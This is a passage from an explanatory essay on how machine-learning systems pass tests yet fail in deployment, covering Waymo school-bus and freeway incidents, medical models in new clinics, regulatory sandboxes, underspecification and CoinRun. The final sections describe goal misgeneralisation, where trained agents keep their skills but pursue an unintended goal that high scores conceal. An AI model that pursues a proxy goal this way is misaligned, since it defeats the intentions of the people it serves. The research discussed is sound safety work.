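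A session of that size was probably too small to show that the problem was solved. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so twelve citations in seven weeks would be around one per thousand encounters or fewer, although there must have been violations that nobody recorded. Suppose each car met a bus every two minutes in the car park, making 240 encounters. If the cars failed once in 1,000 encounters, they would complete the session without a failure 79% of the time. Even this overstates the value of the test, because 240 encounters with the same seven buses in the same car park are far from independent. The session was better suited to checking whether particular lights or bus designs confused the cars.

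The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Without either measure, Waymo was in effect testing its fix on public roads with children present.

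### The remote worker who answered "No"

The best-documented incident took place in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus.

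The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before anyone answered. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, and none hit anyone.

If "the system under test" means only the software, it performed fairly well until it received the worker's answer. It stopped when human drivers did not, and it requested help. But the children's safety depended on the software, the video link, the worker and whatever rule determined how much weight the car gave the worker's answer. Waymo classifies the cars as Level 4, which means that they can drive within approved areas without a person having to take over. The worker did not take over, but supplied information that determined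 what the car did.

Testing the car and the staff separately could also miss this failure. The car might pass a test with a simulated assistant who always answers correctly, and the staff might pass one with clear pictures and plenty of time. A test of the two together would need real workers looking at the video they normally see, with their normal workload. It should also include deliberately wrong answers, to find out whether the car drives on when its own cameras show a stop arm. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No" or why the software was unsure.

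Small error rates also add up in a large fleet. As an invented example, say Waymo's cars meet 5,000 school buses a week and send remote workers a question about one in 100 of them. If the workers answer one question in 50 wrongly, they give one wrong answer a week, even if the software has no faults. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote workers.

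### The recall query of November 2026

The violations continued into the spring, and the NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

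Incidents continued after the fix, so it did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the end of March came about 19 weeks later. If there had been 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and the fix had then halved the weekly rate, there would have been about 21 in the next 19 weeks, so most incidents would still have come after the fix. Measuring its effect would require the dates of the incidents and the number of buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from a small website, adds that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing.

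Waymo's reply is also inconclusive. Violations can go uncited because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. Still, several months without a citation in cities whose school districts were watching closely is some evidence of improvement.

Part of NHTSA's task is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has attributed the failures to missing training or test data. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that it thought its data on school buses might be too narrow, but this is an inference. Waymo traced the autumn violations to a decision the software made after the car had already stopped or slowed for the bus, and on 12 January a person gave the car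 a wrong answer. These are the two most detailed explanations, and neither fits the one in *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026), a column in the trade magazine School Transportation News, which blames perception systems that struggle with contextual cues.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar experience on freeways, where it stopped operating its cars in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company also suspended freeway service elsewhere.

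Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which its cars entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without a collision. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. For now, the remedy for the closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways altogether. This is the same precaution as switching off the county's deer sign in fog, but it is easier to apply because maps show where the freeways are. It would be harder to apply to school buses, because no map lists every place where one will stop.

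### When the traffic lights went out

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a different kind of problem because it affected many cars at once. School Transportation News briefly reported that hundreds of Waymo vehicles stopped and caused gridlock, but it didn't explain why they stopped. The event closely resembles Koopman's example of robotaxis in a city where all the traffic lights go out.

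Miles of ordinary driving can't test how driverless cars handle a power cut. If 500 cars meet the same power cut, that is closer to one trial than to 500, because they all run the same software and face the same dark junctions. A developer can't wait for enough real power cuts to apply the rule of three, so it has to simulate them or switch off the traffic lights on a closed course.

Testing also has to cover many cars at once. One car that stops at a dark junction and asks for help is a minor nuisance that a remote worker can handle. If hundreds of cars ask at the same time, the queue for help could become the main problem, even if every car and worker does exactly what they did in testing. A closed course with two cars would never produce that queue.

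### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's main answer to its critics is its crash record. In December 2025, it claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

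Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. This is good evidence that the cars handle most driving well. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare for the miles driven so far to be conclusive, and almost no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses. The crash rate doesn't count cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone, or that drive into a closed construction zone and out again.

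A single crash can also be hard to compare with human driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison covers only braking after the child appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly past parked cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places.

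Waymo says it is confident that its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard, illegally passing stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to Blad. In Austin, though, about 98% of drivers ticketed for this never get a second ticket, FOX 7 Austin reported, while Waymo got many. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its software drives a whole fleet and so meets far more buses than any one person does.

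Comparing violations per bus encountered would be fairer. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 3,500 in the half of the school year in which Waymo's cars committed 24. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver in Austin only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus there, or one in 145. Waymo's figure of "thousands" of encounters a week covers the whole country, so it doesn't show what share of the encounters in Austin involved its cars.

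## Medical models that met different patients and clinics

A hospital can check a diagnostic model by running it on its own patients and comparing the output with their doctors' final diagnoses. This is *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from a place that contributed nothing to its development. The county's test on held-out photographs was internal, whereas an external test would have used photographs from another county's cameras. Several medical models have done well in internal tests on thousands of cases but badly in external tests or once nurses and doctors began to use them.

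### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage is not caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in its screening programme photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a classifier that could give a result in under ten minutes. In the laboratory, it identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

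Google had tested the classifier on 25,326 photographs from the Thai programme. It missed fewer cases than human graders did but raised slightly more false alarms. All of those photographs were *gradable*, meaning clear enough for someone to judge, so the test left out the unclear pictures that would cause the most trouble.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The researchers observed and interviewed the nurses, and found that the system required better images than the clinics could reliably produce. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

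Google's engineers had built in this rejection as a precaution, one that the county's deer classifier lacks. However, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye and the trip was unnecessary. If the system was right about 90% of the images it accepted, then at most 72% of all images received a correct answer.

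The internet connection caused delays too. Uploading each image to a remote server took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph per eye, uploading alone would limit a clinic to 20 or 30 patients an hour. One nurse said they had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

Testing on more blurred photographs would have made the rejections predictable, but adding retinal photographs to the test set would not have revealed the slow uploads. Training on blurred photographs might have reduced the number of rejections, though it could not help when the picture didn't show the retina. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patients' medical records,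 and the system no longer automatically sent every such patient to an ophthalmologist.

The classifier, meanwhile, remained accurate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the system on 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. The laboratory test had predicted this accuracy, but it did not measure patients' frustration in the waiting room, which could occur even when the classifier was accurate.

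### The Epic sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals have set the model to alert staff when the score is high.

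Epic built and tested the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so it had no obvious shortage of records. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own hospital's records. Their study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

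The usual measure for such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

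An AUC is a poor guide to what a ward would experience, so consider 1,000 hospital stays. About 70 involve sepsis. The model sends an alert for about 180 patients, of whom 22 (12%) have sepsis. The other 158 alerts are false, and the model misses 48 of the 70 sepsis cases, or about two-thirds. If we assume that a nurse or doctor needs ten minutes to check each patient flagged, the alerts take 30 hours of staff time, or about 80 minutes for each of the 22 sepsis cases. Staff may also begin to ignore the alerts, since about seven in eight are false.

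Accuracy would again be misleading. In this example, the model is 79% accurate, while a model that never sent an alert would be 93% accurate, because 930 of the 1,000 patients don't have sepsis.

Singh blamed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures mainly on how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in US quality rules and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

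The two AUCs therefore measure performance on different tasks, so 0.63 doesn't by itself show how much worse the model performed in the real world. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two groups differed about definitions. The Michigan question is more useful to doctors, though, because an alert about sepsis they are already treating doesn't help them. Epic could have tested many more encounters with its own labels without discovering this problem.

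The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can raise its score because of that suspicion and appear to have predicted the disease.

### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It has a different mathematical form, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, using the scores it produced while staff were relying on it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were roughly as good as the developer's. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to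 0.84.

The alarms remain a burden. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases, and their results convert to approximately these numbers:

| Per 1,000 encounters | Cases of sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 70 | 22 | 48 | 158 |
| Second version, Michigan, 2024–25 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
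| Second version, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |

The first two rows use different definitions of sepsis and different alert thresholds, so they aren't strictly comparable. When Wong and colleagues compared the versions on the same patients at the same 60% catch rate, the old one flagged 7 to 14 patients for every true case and the new one 4 to 8.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases, even though both hospitals used the same product and had adjusted it to their own records.

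The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases, not 60%.

Even the AUC depends on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, its AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each stay once and 0.75 when they checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours. The second measure is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert arrives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that most studies of these models don't examine both. It also reports that outside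 tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's claimed range. The Michigan result came from one hospital, and a test at another could have given a reassuring result.

By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### X-rays that identified the hospital

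An earlier study of chest X-rays shows how a model can pass an internal test by learning about hospitals instead of disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

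Pneumonia was the diagnosis for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the X-ray department, and X-rays there were also labeled as pneumonia more liberally. Because the rates differed so much, anyone who knew only which hospital an X-ray came from could make a good guess about the diagnosis.

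AUC is the probability that a rule ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, with ties counting as half. In the joint test set, about 92% of X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without come from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore gets about 73% of pairs right. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. This gives an AUC of 0.73 + 0.125, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

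The researchers trained a separate network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. But most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the marker would not have solved the problem.

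This still doesn't prove that the *pneumonia* network used the hospital as a clue, since a network may be able to learn something without relying on it. The best evidence comes from an experiment where researchers selected 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and controlled how many had pneumonia, always keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in the selected X-rays | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
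|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The number of patients stayed the same, but as the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the internal score rose and the external score fell. A developer who looked only at the internal scores would have chosen the model that scored worst in Indiana.

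Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 came from the inflated first score rather than a loss of skill in an unfamiliar hospital. The original network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did at least as well in Indiana as at either hospital that supplied its training data. The Indiana score is a rough estimate (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained.

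### Separating the causes

One external score can show that a model does worse somewhere else without showing why. The reasons matter because each needs a different test.

The second Epic model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, where most began later. People who develop sepsis during a hospital stay are often seriously ill with something else, which makes the early signs of sepsis harder to detect. A study of the first version in nine connected hospitals found a similar pattern, and its researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals can measure such differences before using a model by running it on their own past records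 and reporting results separately for each group of patients.

Equipment can differ even if the patients are identical. The cameras in Thailand's eye-screening programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Retinal classifiers that differ only in the random numbers used in training can disagree on images from a new type of camera. Photographing the same eyes with two cameras would isolate the camera's effect, but comparing two clinics wouldn't, because the patients would differ too.

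A model can also use differences in equipment as a clue to the diagnosis. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable X-ray machines on its wards and another's in the emergency department, and its archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments apart perfectly on a test set of 6,254 X-rays, which could help it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Even a model trained, tested and used in a single hospital can therefore base its predictions on which machine took the X-ray instead of on signs of disease.

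How a clinic operates affects what data a model receives and when. Two hospitals with the same patients could get different results from the second Epic model because one sends blood to its laboratory faster and so has a usable score sooner. Testers can find such a delay in old records if the records include the time each result became available, but they need a trial in a working clinic to learn how long a queue will grow when a new system slows the nurses down.

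External validation is least able to detect a model's reliance on clues found at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in the NIH collection show the tube. A model that learns to spot tubes could pass validation at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. Epic's use of antibiotic orders raises a similar problem. In both cases, the useful test is on patients whose treatment has not begun.

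A model's performance can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution that covered a partly later period.

### Imaging models in later tests

Imaging models have had mixed results outside the laboratory. A team led from the University of Washington tested seven retinal algorithms from four countries on 311,000 images from more than 23,000 US veterans. Experienced ophthalmologists were more accurate than six of them and tied with the seventh, according to HealthExec. Performance varied between products, so a good trial of one retinal classifier is little evidence of how well another will do the same task.

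*Study shows potential of AI-powered diabetic eye screenings*, in Review of Optometry, reports a different evaluation, in which an AI system caught 86% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 86% of the others, enough to meet the US regulator's thresholds. The system classed 15.4% of the images as ungradable, about twice the rate of the human reading centre, so the problem the Thai nurses had was not limited to Thailand.

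Breast screening is a more encouraging case, and the testing followed a sensible order. Google first tested a system for reading mammograms on past images, then connected it to 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect anyone's care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* says the second phase included checks for distribution shift. Researchers also tracked how many women the system would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit the local services. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system found more of the cancers than the first human reader did, with a similar rate of false alarms.

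A silent trial can expose a wrong threshold or an incompatible machine before any patient is at risk. But because nobody acts on the output, it can't show whether radiologists would trust the system too much or ignore it.

### Regulatory sandboxes and monitoring after release

Approval rules in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require an AI tool to improve patients' outcomes, MIT Technology Review noted in its report on the Thai study. Regulators have since begun to pay more attention to the settings in which these tools are used.

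One approach is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that runs for a limited time on agreed terms, partly to teach the regulator what evidence to ask for. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The pilot included Philips software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, with the concern that it may invent a finding. It also included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors a hospital's AI tools for changes in performance.

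The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses the same subject in three articles. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other member states. A company that takes part receives a report on what it did and learned, which it can use as evidence when it seeks approval. The company remains liable for any harm it causes, but authorities won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

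Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. A company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and can be extended once by another six. As adopted in 2024, the article applied to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Medical devices remained under separate rules for clinical studies.

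Under Article 72 of the Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must plan how to monitor them after release, then collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

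Monitoring after release addresses a weakness that all the earlier tests share, because it uses the actual patients, machines and staff. But Lin and colleagues note that the supplier often has the most complete records of a system's use and an interest in what they show. They recommend that outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

A sepsis model's alert can also help make itself look correct. It may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how researchers later decide whether the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to the second version, and found no significant change. Testing both versions with the alerts hidden from doctors would have been cleaner, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts and couldn't switch them off.

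## Learned rules that the test data cannot tell apart

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could raise its internal score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, so a network that ignored the hospital would have scored lower. In other cases, a good rule and a bad one get the same score. For example, if the county's deer had appeared only in photographs taken at dawn, a rule that detected dawn light would have scored the same as one that detected deer.

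D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data. Even with the same type of model and the same training data, the resulting rule depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

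Two rules f and g can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers, so

|error_test(f) − error_test(g)| ≤ P_test(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If the rules never disagree on the kind of input the test contains, the right-hand side is zero and their scores are identical, however large the test. The same inequality holds in deployment with P_deploy in place of P_test, but the rules may disagree often there.

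D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they believe is cancerous, so a classifier of lesion photographs does better if it relies on the ink. Every model trained on those photographs should develop roughly the same defect. With underspecification, models trained in the same way can have different defects, and some may have none.

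### Three epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infectious people, I, changes at the rate

β · (I/N) · S − I/D

N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so S is close to N and the number of cases grows at a rate of about β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

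Here are three invented diseases in a city of one million:

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | Infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 a day | 15,000 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 a day | 63,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 a day | 300,000 |

(The share of the city that is infectious at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β · D.)

In the first weeks, the three curves are almost the same, so a forecaster who fits the model to data from those weeks could predict any of the three peaks. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting program started its search. They generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so the forecasts did not vary because the model was wrong.

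More careful counting in those weeks would add very little. Waiting for the curve to bend would settle the question, but by then the forecast would be much less useful. Epidemiologists instead use another kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to help determine D.

### Training the same model fifty times

Nobody can write down all the rules that a large neural network might have learned. D'Amour and colleagues therefore use a simple procedure to look for underspecification:

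1. Train the same model many times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training).
2. Check that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out score.
3. Run a *stress test*, which deliberately changes the inputs or conditions, and see whether the models still agree.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies classified 75.9% of the held-out images correctly, with a variation of about 0.11 percentage points, or 55 of the 50,000 images. The paper also describes 30 versions of a larger model, Big Transfer, which shared their initial training and differed only in the final stage. These scored 86.2%, with a variation of 0.09 points. A developer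 looking at these scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy of either model to another.

D'Amour and colleagues found that these scores left substantial uncertainty about how the models would handle different kinds of images. The spread between the copies matters because it shows that the training data did not determine how the classifier should handle blur. The retinal classifiers that disagreed on images from a new type of camera had the same problem. If every copy had lost the same 20 points on blurred images, the likely explanation would be that blurred images are harder or that the training data favoured a bad rule.

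Held-out scores can be of little help in choosing between models, as an example from genetics shows. Researchers predict traits such as the pressure inside the eye by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers group them and use one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variant they took from each group. The predictors did about equally well on held-out data from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British.

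The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. If the results follow a bell-shaped distribution, the better of two predictors on the British data is also better on the non-British data about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data, but no better on the non-British data.

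D'Amour and colleagues also study a simplified neural network in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the second. They prove that two such networks with different random weights have practically the same test error, but that an adversary can choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples either network's error and hardly affects the other's. Because the shift is chosen deliberately, the proof doesn't show how often one would occur by chance. It does suggest that one trained model passing a stress test may be little evidence that the next would pass, even if the developer changes only the seed.

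### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well game-playing programs, or *agents*, handle levels they have not seen. A computer generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. In the original game, the coin is always at the far right.

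Agents learn CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to obtain more reward. In the version used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent earns 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else, so the reward exactly matches what the researchers wanted. But an agent could earn it by learning either of two rules, "get the coin" or "run right".

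Suppose that both rules avoid the obstacles equally well. Let Cᵢ be the reward for getting the coin on level i, and Rᵢ the reward for running right. With the coin at the right-hand end, both are 10 on every level, so over N levels

Σ (Cᵢ − Rᵢ) = 0

This is true however many levels there are. In the calculations about driverless cars, each extra mile without a death slightly lowered the bound on the death rate, but an extra CoinRun level of this kind gives no information about which rule the agent has learned. The same problem arises during training, where nothing in the reward pushes the agent towards the coin, so it may learn whichever rule is easier.

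Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck on the first obstacle would have failed in a more ordinary and obvious way.

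A score alone can hide this difference. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent did not seek it out and kept moving right, past the coin. It still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but the route to the right often passes through the coin, and a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. Better dodging of monsters and lava could explain the other 3.63 points.

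Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compare two explanations of the agent's path, that it is pursuing a goal or that it is following fixed responses. On a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so developers must still rely mostly on experiments such as moving the coin.

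### What a few different levels changed

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin in a random place on a small share of the levels. Changing 2% of the levels made the agents much better at going for the coin in new places, and changing more levels helped further.

In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000. These 2,000 levels made a large difference because the rules gave different results on them. Another 2,000 levels of the old kind would not have affected the choice between the rules. The original levels had very varied obstacles, but the coin was always in the same position.

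An ordinary overall score could have hidden the problem. If an agent that always runs right picks up a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, it fails on 44.5% of the changed levels, which is 0.9% of all levels. It would score 99.1% overall, compared with 100% for an agent that learned the right rule. A developer would have to score the changed levels separately to see that the first agent fails on almost half of them.

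The new cases don't have to cover everything the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a version of the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one, because the variation in training was enough to make "get the coin" the better rule.

But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, going to the corner no longer always led to it, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. So the 2% figure from CoinRun is a poor guide to how many unusual cases another system would need.

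The relative numbers of objects already seen in training can matter too. In a different maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

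### Disagreements that nobody has thought of

Moving the coin seems an obvious test once someone has suggested it, but developers of a real system don't know which two rules their data have failed to separate. Advising them to collect cases on which the rules disagree may therefore seem to assume knowledge they don't have. There are three main replies to this objection, and each helps with part of the problem.

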